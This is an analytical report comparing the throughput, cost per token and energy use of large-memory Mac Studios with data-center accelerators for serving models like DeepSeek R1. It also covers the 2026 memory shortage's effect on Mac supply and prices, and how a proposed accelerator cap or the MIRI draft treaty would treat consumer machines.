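| 2 | 16 | 57 billion | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 31 | 95 billion | 1.6 times |
| 8 | 57 | 163 billion | 1.8 times |
| 16 | 102 | 277 billion | 2.1 times |
| 64 | 222 | 585 billion | 4 times |
| 256 | 256 | 671 billion | 14 times |

Up to about 16 simultaneous requests, each doubling of their number raises total throughput by only 15 to 30 percent. Once the requests together use nearly every expert, the machine has few additional weights to read, so further requests add little processing time until it reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed or memory capacity.

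The few available measurements fit this reasonably well. In oMLX's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an M3 Ultra with 512 GB generated 19.3 tokens per second for one request and 26.4 for two at once, or 1.37 times as many. V3.2 is almost the same size as R1 and built in much the same way. Another oMLX user ran a model that took up 392 GB on the same type of machine and got 16.6 tokens per second for one request, 30.3 for four and 43.5 for eight.

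The gain for eight requests, 2.6 times, is higher than the table's estimate. One likely reason is that a batch can also share some of the overhead described earlier, the roughly half of R1's 57 milliseconds per token that wasn't spent reading at full bandwidth. Real requests also don't use experts at random. Those on similar subjects probably use many of the same experts, which saves some reading.

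Limited memory keeps a Mac from simply moving up to batches of 256. V3.2's peak memory use rose from 354 GB with about 1,000 tokens of text to 382 GB with about 32,000, or roughly 0.9 MB per token. If the GPU can use 472 GB, there is room for about 134,000 tokens across all requests. When DeepSeek's service generated a token in February 2025, the cache held an average of 4,989 earlier tokens for that request. At that length, the Mac has room for about 27 requests. The time needed to read the weights would by itself limit the Mac to about 100 tokens per second in total, or fewer than four per user. A program that stored DeepSeek's cache in its compressed form could fit more requests, but each user would still get slow answers.

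DeepSeek avoids this problem by dividing the experts among many servers, which makes the batches much larger and the matrix multiplications more efficient, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Suppose a hundred accelerators, each with 88 users, share one copy of the model's experts. Every step then processes 8,800 tokens, and each expert receives about 275 of them. Each accelerator also holds only a few experts per layer, which leaves more memory for KV caches. This works because the connections between accelerators are fast. Thunderbolt links a handful of Macs at most, and every added user would add to the data sent over the cables.

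### What SiliconBench found on a Mac

SiliconBench is the most systematic test of simultaneous requests on Macs. For its main test, Zhang and colleagues ran nine serving programs on one computer with an M5 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory. All nine served the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B at 16 bits. They sent 100 chat prompts of 21 to 3,500 tokens and 100 agent prompts of 300 to 8,900 tokens, with 1, 8 or 16 requests open at a time. Total output is the number of generated tokens divided by the whole running time, including the time spent reading prompts.

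Only one program, vllm-metal, more than doubled its output on both kinds of prompt when going from 1 request to 16. Its output rose to 3.65 times its single-request level on chat prompts and 2.71 times on agent prompts. At 16 agent requests, it produced the first token after a median of 219 milliseconds, while most of the others took more than a second. SGLang's Mac version slowed on agent prompts, from 80.6 tokens per second to 45.3. At 16 requests, mistral.rs crashed and mlx-lm completed only 2 of the 100 agent prompts.

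The benefit of processing requests together depends heavily on how a program combines requests of different lengths. Some programs pad every prompt in a batch to the length of the longest. Zhang and colleagues sent prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens to mlx-lm, which padded all three to 30,000 tokens and wasted 61 percent of the work. This did little harm on a 64 GB Mac. On a 32 GB Mac, macOS ran short of memory and began compressing the KV cache, and the three requests took 2.5 times as long together as they did one after another. vllm-metal instead packs the real tokens end to end, and can process one user's prompt in the same pass that generates another user's answer. These features aren't enough by themselves, since hf_transformers has them too and gained only 1.23 times on chat.

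The same prompts gave much larger gains on a DGX Spark, where the CUDA versions of vLLM and SGLang gained 6.9 to 7.7 times on chat prompts and 4.3 to 4.6 times on agent prompts. The difference is clearest with Gemma-4-E4B, a somewhat larger model from Google.

| Gemma-4-E4B at 16 bits | One request | 16 requests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Pro with vllm-metal, chat | 24.3 tokens/s | 151.8 tokens/s | 6.2 times |
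| DGX Spark with vLLM, chat | 17.2 tokens/s | 238.5 tokens/s | 13.9 times |
| M5 Pro with vllm-metal, agent | 21.1 tokens/s | 63.6 tokens/s | 3.0 times |
| DGX Spark with vLLM, agent | 16.1 tokens/s | 226.4 tokens/s | 14.1 times |

The Mac is faster with one request, and the DGX Spark is much faster with 16. The Spark's lead with 16 is consistent with its greater arithmetic speed, but the machines ran different software with different settings, so the test can't separate the effect of the hardware from those differences.

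SiliconBench's main weakness here is that its main model, Qwen3-0.6B, is so small. It takes up about 1.2 GB, less than a three-hundredth of R1's size. With a model this small, fixed overhead such as launching operations takes up much of the time for each token, and batching spreads that overhead well. Larger models seem to gain less from batching. Barrios sent 16 simultaneous requests to an M4 Max and measured a gain of 3.7 times for Qwen3-0.6B but only 2.6 times for a model with 8 billion parameters.

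A follow-up test in SiliconBench ran Qwen 3.8 27B at 8 bits on the agent prompts. Going from one request at a time to four raised total output by only 24 to 33 percent in the three programs tested. With a single request, vllm-metal took about 108 milliseconds to write each token, a rate of more than nine tokens per second, but it averaged only 3.9 tokens per second over the whole run. More than half the time must have gone to reading prompts, or prefill. Batching adds little during prefill because the arithmetic units are already busy, so a Mac that serves agents gains less from extra users than decode speeds suggest.

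The main test also used a single M5 Pro, which isn't a chip anyone would choose to serve large models. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations once, and their main chat and agent prompt sets exclude texts longer than 10,000 tokens and answers longer than 1,000. They tested no models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the oMLX results are still the best evidence for models of that size.

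### The same DeepSeek model on a Mac and on accelerators

DeepSeek's figure of 1,850 tokens per second per accelerator covers only the servers generating answers, not those processing prompts. Over the 24 hours DeepSeek described, its service used an average of about 227 servers and generated 168 billion tokens, or about 1,070 tokens per second for each accelerator in use. The service also took in 608 billion prompt tokens, 56 percent of which it could load from a stored KV cache instead of processing them again.

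With the same mix of work, an M3 Ultra would generate about 14 tokens per second, based on the speeds the oMLX user measured for V3.2 with 4,000 tokens of text. By this comparison, one H800 in early 2025 did the work of about 77 Macs.

More recent measurements come from InferenceX, a benchmark run by the chip-industry research company SemiAnalysis. The benchmark increases the number of simultaneous requests in steps and records each accelerator's throughput at a given speed per user. Each request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. InferenceX counts both prompt and answer tokens, so the model wrote only about a ninth of the reported tokens.

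In the V3.2 measurements with 8,000 tokens of text, the M3 Ultra processed prompts at 169.7 tokens per second and wrote at 15.1. At those speeds, one request in this workload takes 48 seconds of reading and 68 seconds of writing, for a total throughput of about 79 tokens per second. The table compares this with the results in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* (runs up to May 2026) and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* (runs up to July 2026).

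| Hardware and load | Writing speed per user | Prompt and answer tokens per second, per chip | Answer tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra, one request | 15 tokens/s | 79 | 9 |
| M3 Ultra, eight requests (estimate) | 5 tokens/s | 124 | 14 |
| M5 Ultra, one request (estimate) | 22 tokens/s | 158 | 18 |
| M5 Ultra, eight requests (estimate) | 7 tokens/s | 310 | 34 |
| H200, many requests | 50 tokens/s | 982 | 109 |
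| H200, many requests | 30 tokens/s | 1,388 | 154 |
| B300, many requests | 50 tokens/s | 1,779 | 198 |
| B300, many requests | 30 tokens/s | 2,207 | 245 |

The estimates for eight requests assume that decode throughput rises 2.6 times, as in the oMLX result for the 392 GB model, and that prefill throughput does not rise. The M5 Ultra estimates also assume, generously, that Apple's claim of four times faster prompt processing holds for this model and that decode speeds up in line with memory bandwidth.

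An H200 does 12 to 17 times as much work as an M3 Ultra serving one request at a time, and a B300 does 22 to 28 times as much. A server usually has eight H200s, which match 100 to 140 M3 Ultras. The server also generates text two to three times as fast for each user and runs the model at 8 bits per parameter, whereas the Mac needs a 4-bit version. An H200 could do only three to five times as much work as an M5 Ultra serving eight requests at once, but each of the Mac's users would get only about seven tokens per second.

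These ratios are far below the 77 for DeepSeek's own service. InferenceX uses longer prompts relative to the answers, doesn't give the server a stored cache, and requires faster answers for each user. DeepSeek also spread the model over many more accelerators. A large company with real traffic can probably get more out of an H200 than the table shows, so the table is better for comparing a Mac with an ordinary server than with the best-run data centers.

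The highest InferenceX figures are easy to misread. SemiAnalysis gives a peak of 15,868 tokens per second for R1 on a B300, but when separate chips handle prefill and decode, the benchmark divides the output by the number of chips in only one of the two groups. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* warns that such results aren't comparable with the rest. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports up to 71,955 tokens per second per accelerator in a test of coding agents. Agents resend the same long text at every step, so most of these are almost certainly prompt tokens that the server had already processed, and the figure isn't comparable with the speed at which a Mac generates text.

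Data-center hardware can also be much faster than a Mac for a single user if the operator accepts lower total output. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens per second per user for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on one server with B200 accelerators. An M3 Ultra runs the closely related GLM-5.2 at 18 tokens per second.

### A smaller model, from one request to 128

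gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fits on a single accelerator and on a Mac with 128 GB, which makes the effect of load easier to see. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) ran it on one H200 with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. An M5 Max with 40 GPU cores appears in oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8*, with about 1,000 tokens of text.

| Requests | H200, total writing speed | H200, per user | M5 Max, total writing speed | M5 Max, per user |
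|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 tokens/s | 190 tokens/s | 85 tokens/s | 85 tokens/s |
| 2 | 308 tokens/s | 154 tokens/s | 120 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |
| 4 | 480 tokens/s | 120 tokens/s | 154 tokens/s | 39 tokens/s |
| 16 | 1,168 tokens/s | 73 tokens/s | – | – |
| 128 | 2,668 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s | – | – |

The H200 is 2.2 times as fast as the M5 Max when each handles one request, and 3.1 times as fast when each handles four. At full load, the H200 produces 17 times as much output as the Mac does with four requests. The Mac might gain more from larger batches. An M5 Ultra should also do better, perhaps running almost twice as fast as the M5 Max.

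Software accounts for part of the gap. A different user with the same type of chip but an earlier version of the program got only 1.26 times as much output from four requests at once as from one, compared with 1.82 times for the later version. According to oMLX, longer texts also reduced that user's writing speed for one request, from 79.7 tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of text to 14.0 with 128,000. At the longer length, the first word took more than four minutes to appear.

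On the InferenceX workload, the M5 Max would process about 470 tokens per second, counting prompts and answers. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 for an H100 at 50 tokens per second per user, 19 times as many. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* reports 44,489 for the newer B200, about 94 times as many. The gap is wider than for R1, probably because gpt-oss-120b leaves more of the accelerator's memory free for large batches.

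### Tokens per dollar

Hardware Corner put the price of a 512 GB M3 Ultra at about $10,000 in early 2025. Over four years of continuous use, that comes to 29 cents per hour, and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 3 cents. SemiAnalysis estimates the hourly cost of an H200 at $1.22 for the largest cloud companies and $2.05 for an ordinary customer who rents one.

| DeepSeek on the InferenceX workload | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per dollar |
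|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra, one request | $1.09 | 0.9 million |
| M3 Ultra, eight requests (estimate) | $0.69 | 1.4 million |
| H200 at $2.05 per hour, 50 tokens/s per user | $0.58 | 1.7 million |
| H200 at $1.22 per hour, 50 tokens/s per user | $0.34 | 2.9 million |
| H200 at $1.22 per hour, 30 tokens/s per user | $0.24 | 4.1 million |

The gap per dollar is much narrower than the gap per chip because a Mac is much cheaper than an accelerator. A busy Mac costs two to five times as much per token as a large cloud company's H200. With eight requests at once, its cost per token is close to what a small customer would pay by renting an H200. If the Mac lasts only two years, the period Benazir and Lin use, its cost for one request at a time rises to about $2.09 per million tokens.

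The M5 Ultra would be more competitive at the M3 Ultra's price, but its 512 GB version costs far more. Once electricity is counted, that version would have to cost at most about $8,500 to match an H200 at 30 tokens per second per user, even with eight requests and the generous speeds assumed above.

Benazir and Lin concluded that Macs are cost-effective for very large models. They compared Macs with Nvidia workstation cards that served one request at a time, and deliberately left out data-center accelerators. Their result is useful for choosing a personal machine, but of little use for estimating the cost of serving many people.

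### Tokens per kilowatt-hour

Lee's M3 Ultra drew 160 to 180 watts while running R1. If it draws the same power while processing prompts (it may well draw more), it would handle about 1.7 million tokens per kilowatt-hour on the InferenceX workload, counting prompts and answers. Signal65 measured 680 watts for a fully loaded H200. At that power, the R1 results work out to 5.2 million tokens per kilowatt-hour at 50 tokens per second per user and 7.3 million at 30.

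Those H200 figures leave out the rest of the server and the cooling. On the rough assumption that these bring the total to 1,300 watts per accelerator, the range falls to between 2.7 and 3.8 million, and the H200 does about 1.6 to 4.4 times as much work per unit of energy as a Mac handling one request. This lead is much smaller than the H200's lead in output per chip, and a Mac handling several requests at once could narrow it further.

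The accelerator gets its efficiency from batching. *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, running on two older A100 accelerators, used 0.63 kilowatt-hours per million generated tokens with a single request and 0.09 with 128 requests at once.

Energy comparisons strongly favour Macs when they assume that the data-center GPU serves only one user. *GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a laptop with an M4 Pro chip uses 30 to 40 times less energy per token than data-center GPUs. It calculates 4 joules per token for the H100 by dividing 400 watts by 100 tokens per second for a single user. Signal65's H200 needed about 0.25 joules per token when running gpt-oss-120b with 128 requests. *GreenBench* gives the same figure for the laptop, but with a 9-billion-parameter model, less than a tenth of the size of gpt-oss-120b.

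The laptop's figures are doubtful too. Kannan and colleagues estimated its total power at about 10 watts rather than measuring it at the wall. Ma and Patterson's figures for LPDDR5 imply that the memory alone would draw about 16 watts at the chip's full bandwidth of 273 GB per second. Some of the reported speeds are also too high for that bandwidth. A 4.7 GB model reportedly ran at 96.9 tokens per second on multiple-choice questions, which would require reading 455 GB per second.

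### Macs that would otherwise sit idle

Someone who already owns a Mac Studio may not care whether an H200 is more efficient, because each further token costs almost nothing. *BaseRT* makes this argument for local inference in general, contrasting the fixed cost of a local machine with cloud services that charge for every token. Apple similarly advertises the Mac Studio as a way to run large models "without counting tokens".

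The argument is right about cost. At 1.7 million tokens per kilowatt-hour and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million prompt and answer tokens costs about 9 cents. The same work on an H200 costs 24 to 34 cents, even for the largest cloud companies. The Mac also uses little electricity between requests; Geerling measured less than 10 watts for an idle M3 Ultra. An owner who bought the computer for video editing can run R1 at night for less than a data center would charge.

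The argument doesn't apply to machines that people buy to run models. Their cost per token includes the purchase price, so it is very high when they are used lightly. An M3 Ultra that runs one hour a day for four years costs about $24 per million tokens. If an accelerator cap led companies to buy Macs instead, they would have to keep the Macs busy all day to get near the costs in the table above, and most would still pay more than they do now.

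A low marginal cost also doesn't increase what a machine can produce. An M3 Ultra that serves one DeepSeek request after another for 24 hours processes about 7 million tokens, including 760,000 that it generates. An H200 does that much work in about two hours. Idle Macs can add up to significant capacity only if a great many of them have enough memory.

Some of the idle time would also be hard to use. The model has to stay in memory, leaving less for the owner's other programs, or load again before each session. In SiliconBench, the popular program ollama pushed total memory use to 94 to 97 percent of the limit that macOS recommends for the GPU while handling a single request with a tiny model. Serving strangers' requests would also require software to distribute the work, and the strangers would have to trust the owner with their text.

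Timing reduces the benefit further. DeepSeek used about 227 servers on average over 24 hours but needed 278 at the busiest time. Mac owners tend to work at the same time as other people in their region, so their Macs would have the most spare capacity at night, when demand is low. Idle Macs are best suited to jobs that can wait until morning, such as summarizing a large collection of documents.

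## The 2026 memory shortage and the supply of large-memory Macs

If an accelerator cap pushed buyers towards Macs, Apple would need to make many more machines with 256 or 512 GB of memory. The events of 2026 suggest it couldn't do so quickly. Although interest in local AI was growing, Apple stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio for almost eight months, then brought it back at more than twice the price.

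### From $9,499 to $22,299

The 512 GB Mac Studio cost $9,499 when Apple launched it in March 2025. ServeTheHome's *New 512GB Unified Memory Apple Mac Studio is the Local AI Play* compared it with an $8,999 workstation graphics card with 48 GB. The card cost $187 per gigabyte and the Mac about $19. Wiley (2025), in *High-End Mac Studio product hit with delivery delays*, reported that even then the 512 GB version took two to three weeks to ship, while other versions shipped normally.

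A year later, Apple withdrew the 512 GB option without comment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple pulls $4,000 512GB Mac Studio upgrade option*, deliveries of the 256 GB version had also slipped to May. By May, that version was no longer available either. The table shows the sequence of changes, based mostly on TechRadar's reporting.

| Date | Most memory available with an Ultra chip | Price |
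|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 512 GB | $9,499 |
| March 2026 | 256 GB | upgrade from 96 GB rises from $1,600 to $2,000 |
| May 2026 | 96 GB | $3,999 |
| Late June 2026 | 96 GB | $5,299 |
| August 2026 (M5 Ultra) | 256 GB | $10,799 |
| 28 October 2026 (M5 Ultra) | 512 GB | $22,299 |

When Apple announced the M5 Ultra, it promised the 512GB Mac Studio for late October, according to Cult of Mac's *Mac Studio upgraded with super-fast M5 Max and M5 Ultra processors*. Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026) reported a quoted wait of seven to eight weeks on the first day. In November, TechRadar saw delivery dates that implied a shorter wait.

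Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB adds 416 GB of memory. Apple charged $4,000 for this upgrade in 2025, or $9.62 per gigabyte, and now charges $15,500, or $37.26 per gigabyte. This increase accounts for about 90 percent of the $12,800 rise in the computer's price. Apple also changed how it prices the two steps of the upgrade, which these averages don't show.

| Upgrade | M3 Ultra, before March 2026 | M5 Ultra, autumn 2026 | Increase |
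|---|---|---|---|
| 96 to 256 GB | $10.00 per GB | $25.00 per GB | 2.5 times |
| 256 to 512 GB | $9.38 per GB | $44.92 per GB | 4.8 times |
| 96 to 512 GB | $9.62 per GB | $37.26 per GB | 3.9 times |

In 2025, the second step cost slightly less per gigabyte than the first, but now it costs almost twice as much. TechRadar's *Apple charges over 100% more to double Mac Studio M5 Ultra memory* offers one explanation. The M5 Ultra has 64 memory channels, and Apple reportedly fills them with 4 GB chips in the 256 GB version and scarcer 8 GB chips in the 512 GB version. Apple hasn't confirmed this.

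Two Macs with 256 GB of memory now cost $701 less than one with 512 GB. Muse Spark Open takes about 493 GB at 4 bits, and Meta's setup guide for it lists either two 512 GB machines (about $44,600 in total) or four 256 GB machines (about $43,200). Buyers who choose the smaller machines avoid the scarcest memory chips but need twice as many M5 Ultra processors.

Apple doesn't publish its component costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $37.26 is profit. TechRadar, citing second-hand figures from the research firm IDC, reports that memory costs rose about 350 percent in a year, which would more than cover Apple's increase. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, which is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Apple's retail price for ordinary LPDDR is now within the range that accelerator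 makers can expect to pay for HBM4, the fastest memory available.

The 512 GB machine could match a large cloud company's H200 on cost per token if it cost about $8,500, but it costs $22,299, 2.6 times as much.

### Why HBM and LPDDR compete

HBM, LPDDR and the DDR5 in ordinary PCs and servers are all types of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Manufacturers make them on silicon wafers in the same kinds of factories. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took about 90 percent of DRAM revenue at the end of 2025. All three make HBM, and each decides how to divide its wafers between HBM and other products.

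HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 for the same number of bits, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of each HBM chip's area goes to the vertical connections that join the chips in a stack, and one faulty chip can ruin the whole stack. Tom's Hardware gives no source for the figure, and the ratio to LPDDR may be somewhat different, but it is good enough for a rough conversion. At that ratio, the 80 GB of HBM in an H100 uses as much wafer capacity as about 240 GB of conventional memory, nearly half of what a 512 GB Mac needs.

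Data centers also compete for LPDDR directly. According to TrendForce, cloud companies were already buying LPDDR5X, the type of memory in the M5 Ultra, for AI servers before they began ordering more memory for general-purpose servers. Cloud companies have been willing to pay more than phone and PC makers. TrendForce forecast that in the fourth quarter of 2026 manufacturers would still be moving capacity to server memory, and that supplies for phones would stay tight even though phone production was shrinking, according to *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

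In one quarter of late 2025, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent, but Samsung and SK hynix shipped only a few percent more bits, and Micron's shipments fell about 4 percent. TrendForce expected prices to rise another 90 to 95 percent in the following quarter, to almost three times their level six months earlier. By the third quarter of 2026, industry revenue had reached $192.6 billion, 3.6 times the figure for the end of 2025, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. Most of that growth must have come from higher prices, because manufacturers can't make many more bits without new factories. TrendForce doesn't expect those to bring much relief before 2027 or 2028.

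Forecasts for 2027 mostly predict that prices will rise more slowly rather than fall. TrendForce's quarterly estimates, as EconoTimes reports them, add up to an increase of 8 to 31 percent over the year, while the research firm Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-year. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. Total output is very unlikely to fall that much while prices are so high, so the forecast probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

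### How much of the shortage was demand for local AI

On Apple's earnings call of 30 April 2026, Tim Cook, then chief executive, said that the main constraint on Mac supply was advanced processors, "not memory" (Thurrott, *Apple Says Mac Mini and Mac Studio Are in Short Supply*). TSMC makes these processors on its newest production lines and couldn't quickly increase their output. Cook also said that Apple had "under-called the demand" (Six Colors, 2026). He expected the Mac mini and Mac Studio to stay in short supply for several months because customers had discovered their value for AI and agents "faster than we predicted" (iDrop News, *One Last Record for the Road*).

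In July, he repeated that the root cause was a poor demand forecast, but he was talking about the iPhone and the whole Mac line, whose revenues had grown by 22 and 29 percent respectively (Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). Apple credited the Mac's growth mainly to two laptops, the MacBook Neo and MacBook Pro. Local AI therefore explains only part of the processor shortage, and the Mac Studio had to compete for chips with products that Apple sells in far larger numbers.

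The order in which Apple withdrew its M3 Ultra machines also points to a shortage of memory rather than processors. Apple stopped selling the 512 GB version, then the 256 GB version, but kept selling the one with 96 GB. If it had been short only of M3 Ultra chips, it would have had good reason to put each one in its most expensive computer. The timing fits a memory shortage too, because Tom's Hardware reports that Apple's long-term DRAM supply agreements were thought to run only through the first quarter of 2026.

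Most likely, demand for local AI and slow processor supply caused the long waits for desktop Macs in general, while the memory shortage led Apple to stop selling the versions with the most memory. Demand for local AI probably made those versions even scarcer, since people who run large models want them. Apple doesn't publish sales by model or configuration, so these causes can't be separated more precisely.

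Memory costs drove the price rises. Apple raised prices for most Macs and iPads in June and said it had tried to absorb the costs for as long as possible, according to Engadget's *Here's why Apple's Mac Studio has become so expensive*. Cook told analysts that Apple had raised prices "reluctantly" in what he called "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing". He said that the DRAM market has essentially three suppliers and that Apple was "evaluating all options".

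Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026) reports that processor supply was improving by November because TSMC's new 2-nanometre lines had reduced demand on the older ones. Memory costs were still rising, however, and Apple expected Macs to remain in short supply through the holiday quarter. Its purchase commitments had grown by $33 billion in three months. It also forecast a gross margin of 45 to 46 percent, down from 47.9 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite*. Apple was thus paying part of the higher memory cost, at least across its whole product range.

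### What an accelerator cap would release

A cap that froze accelerator production at its current rate would free no memory for other products and would only stop HBM from taking a larger share. A limit on the total number of accelerators in use would do much more, because once the world reached it, manufacturers could sell accelerators only as replacements.

As an illustration, if HBM used a fifth of all DRAM wafers and a cap halved its production, a tenth of all wafers would become available for other memory. That memory already uses the other four-fifths, so its supply would grow by about 12 percent. Prices would fall, perhaps by a lot, since small changes in supply have raised them so much. But phones, PCs and ordinary servers would all compete for the extra memory. Apple would get only some of it and put only some of that into Mac Studios.

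Even if every released wafer became memory for large Macs, the Macs would replace only a small part of the lost inference. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM. At a ratio of three to one, the same wafer capacity could make about 423 GB of LPDDR, or about 80% of the memory in one 512 GB Mac. On the DeepSeek R1 workload described earlier, an H200 does about three to five times as much work as an M5 Ultra serving eight requests at once. The released memory would therefore replace about a sixth to a quarter of the H200's output, or only about a tenth if each Mac served one request at a time.

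Each of those Macs would also need an M5 Ultra, which contains four pieces of advanced silicon. A cap would help supply these too, because Nvidia's Rubin accelerators and Apple's M5 chips both use versions of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and making fewer accelerators would leave more manufacturing capacity for Apple.

### Demand would rise before supply

A company that could no longer get accelerators or afford to rent them could order Macs the same day, and might well do so before the cap took effect. In 2026, a much smaller rise in demand exceeded Apple's forecast and lengthened delivery times within a few months, even though no rule was pushing buyers towards Macs.

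Memory capacity freed by a fall in HBM orders would reach Macs after a delay, because neither finished HBM nor wafers already partly processed as HBM can be used in them. A DRAM wafer typically spends about three months in the factory, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. If manufacturers started LPDDR wafers as soon as HBM orders fell, Apple might receive the first extra memory after four to six months, and would then have to build and ship the computers. Two to four quarters seems a reasonable estimate for the whole process, but it is based on typical production times, not on a measured switch from HBM to LPDDR.

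Manufacturers have struggled to make even smaller changes. TrendForce reports that they tried to make more low-capacity server modules in late 2026, but limited components, packaging capacity and production-line flexibility kept them from meeting customer demand. HBM and LPDDR differ more from each other than two sizes of server module do, so manufacturers could easily need longer than the estimate above.

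Contracts would further delay lower Mac prices. Long-term agreements with price limits cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to MegaObzor's account of TrendForce's figures. Cloud companies with these agreements might keep taking memory and put it in servers without accelerators. Apple's own commitments could also delay price cuts if they lock in today's memory prices. DRAM prices were already rising sharply at the end of 2025, but Apple didn't raise most Mac prices until late June 2026, partly because it still had cheaper memory in stock. A fall in memory prices would probably take at least as long to reach buyers.

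Large-memory Macs would probably become scarcer and more expensive in the first two to four quarters after a strict cap. After that, they could become cheaper and more plentiful than they would have been without the cap. Announcing the cap a year in advance wouldn't necessarily shorten the shortage. Memory makers would have time to prepare, but accelerator buyers would also have time to stock up, which would raise demand for HBM just before the cap reduced it.

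### If the cap also covered memory

The result would depend on which memory the cap covered. Accelerators use nearly all HBM, so a limit on HBM alone would free up about as many wafers as a limit on accelerators. It would not restrict how much LPDDR Apple could buy.

A limit on all memory for data centers would help Mac buyers more than an accelerator cap, because it would also cover the general-purpose servers that cloud companies now buy to support AI agents. Under an accelerator cap, companies might fill these servers with memory and run open-weight models on their CPUs, using up memory that the cap had freed.

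A limit of, say, 128 GB of memory per computer would prevent Apple from selling machines that can run 400 GB models, whatever happened to the price of memory. Buyers would have to link several smaller machines instead.

A limit on total DRAM production would also keep large-memory Macs scarce. It would make every phone, PC and server more expensive in order to restrict a product that uses a tiny share of the world's memory, so it's hard to imagine governments agreeing to it.

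### How far 2026 is a guide to a capped world

The boom in AI data centers caused the shortage, and a cap would end or at least slow that boom. One can therefore object that Apple's supply in 2026 is a poor guide to how many Macs it could supply under a cap. The claim that data centers caused the shortage is well supported. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will make up 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when their total capital spending will be half again as large. By those estimates, their spending on memory and storage would more than double in a year, while their other capital spending would fall by about 9 percent.

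The objection is right about prices. Once manufacturers had adjusted to a strict cap, $9.62 per gigabyte would probably be a better guide to memory prices than $37.26. The price might even fall below the 2025 level if the factories due in 2027 and 2028 opened just as HBM demand collapsed.

There is much less reason to think a cap would increase supply quickly. It wouldn't change how long it takes to process a wafer or build a factory, and three companies would still make nearly all the memory. They barely increased output when prices rose by half in a quarter. After a cap, they could shift existing wafer capacity from HBM to LPDDR, which is faster than building a factory but would still take months. Apple would also still have to forecast demand for a niche computer and reserve processors well ahead, and in 2026 it got that forecast wrong even without a cap.

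Memory might not stay cheap after the adjustment, either. HBM profits are helping to pay for the new factories, and manufacturers would probably cancel some of them if those profits disappeared. Memory makers have also cut production in downturns to support prices, as they did in 2023. A cap would most likely give Mac buyers a few years of cheap memory after the initial shortage, but supply would then grow more slowly than if the current boom had continued.

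## How proposed agreements and export rules treat consumer machines

Most rules for AI hardware, whether proposed or in force, measure chips by the speed of their arithmetic. A Mac Studio has a lot of memory but modest arithmetic speed, so it falls below nearly all the limits. This was mostly not an oversight, since the rules were meant to prevent the training of dangerous new models or to keep advanced AI hardware out of China, and a computer that runs existing models for one person matters little to either aim. Such a computer matters more under an accelerator cap that is meant to limit inference.

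### A draft treaty that counts operations per second

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, warns that AI far more intelligent than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China to prevent this, but acknowledges that neither government is ready to sign one.

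The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². To make this enforceable, it would require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a total capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit is 15,840 trillion. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same task over a network.

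The draft loosely defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, including GPUs, and may also cover other hardware that works well for AI. Scher and colleagues leave the exact wording to an annex and don't rely on the distinction much. Chips count if they can train or run AI models and their total capacity exceeds the limit. Read literally, this would cover a building with 113 to 135 M5 Ultra Macs, depending on which estimate of the chip's speed is right, or an office tower with about 2,100 iPhone 17s. An annex would surely exclude the phones, but it is less clear whether it would exclude the Macs.

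Scher and colleagues chose the 16-H100 limit partly to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A set that size would also need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even with 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed. Owners of smaller sets could keep them without monitoring, as long as they didn't combine them into larger clusters or use them for banned training. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The timetable for registering hardware allows two years to find every cluster near the limit, and owners of single H100s would never have to register them.

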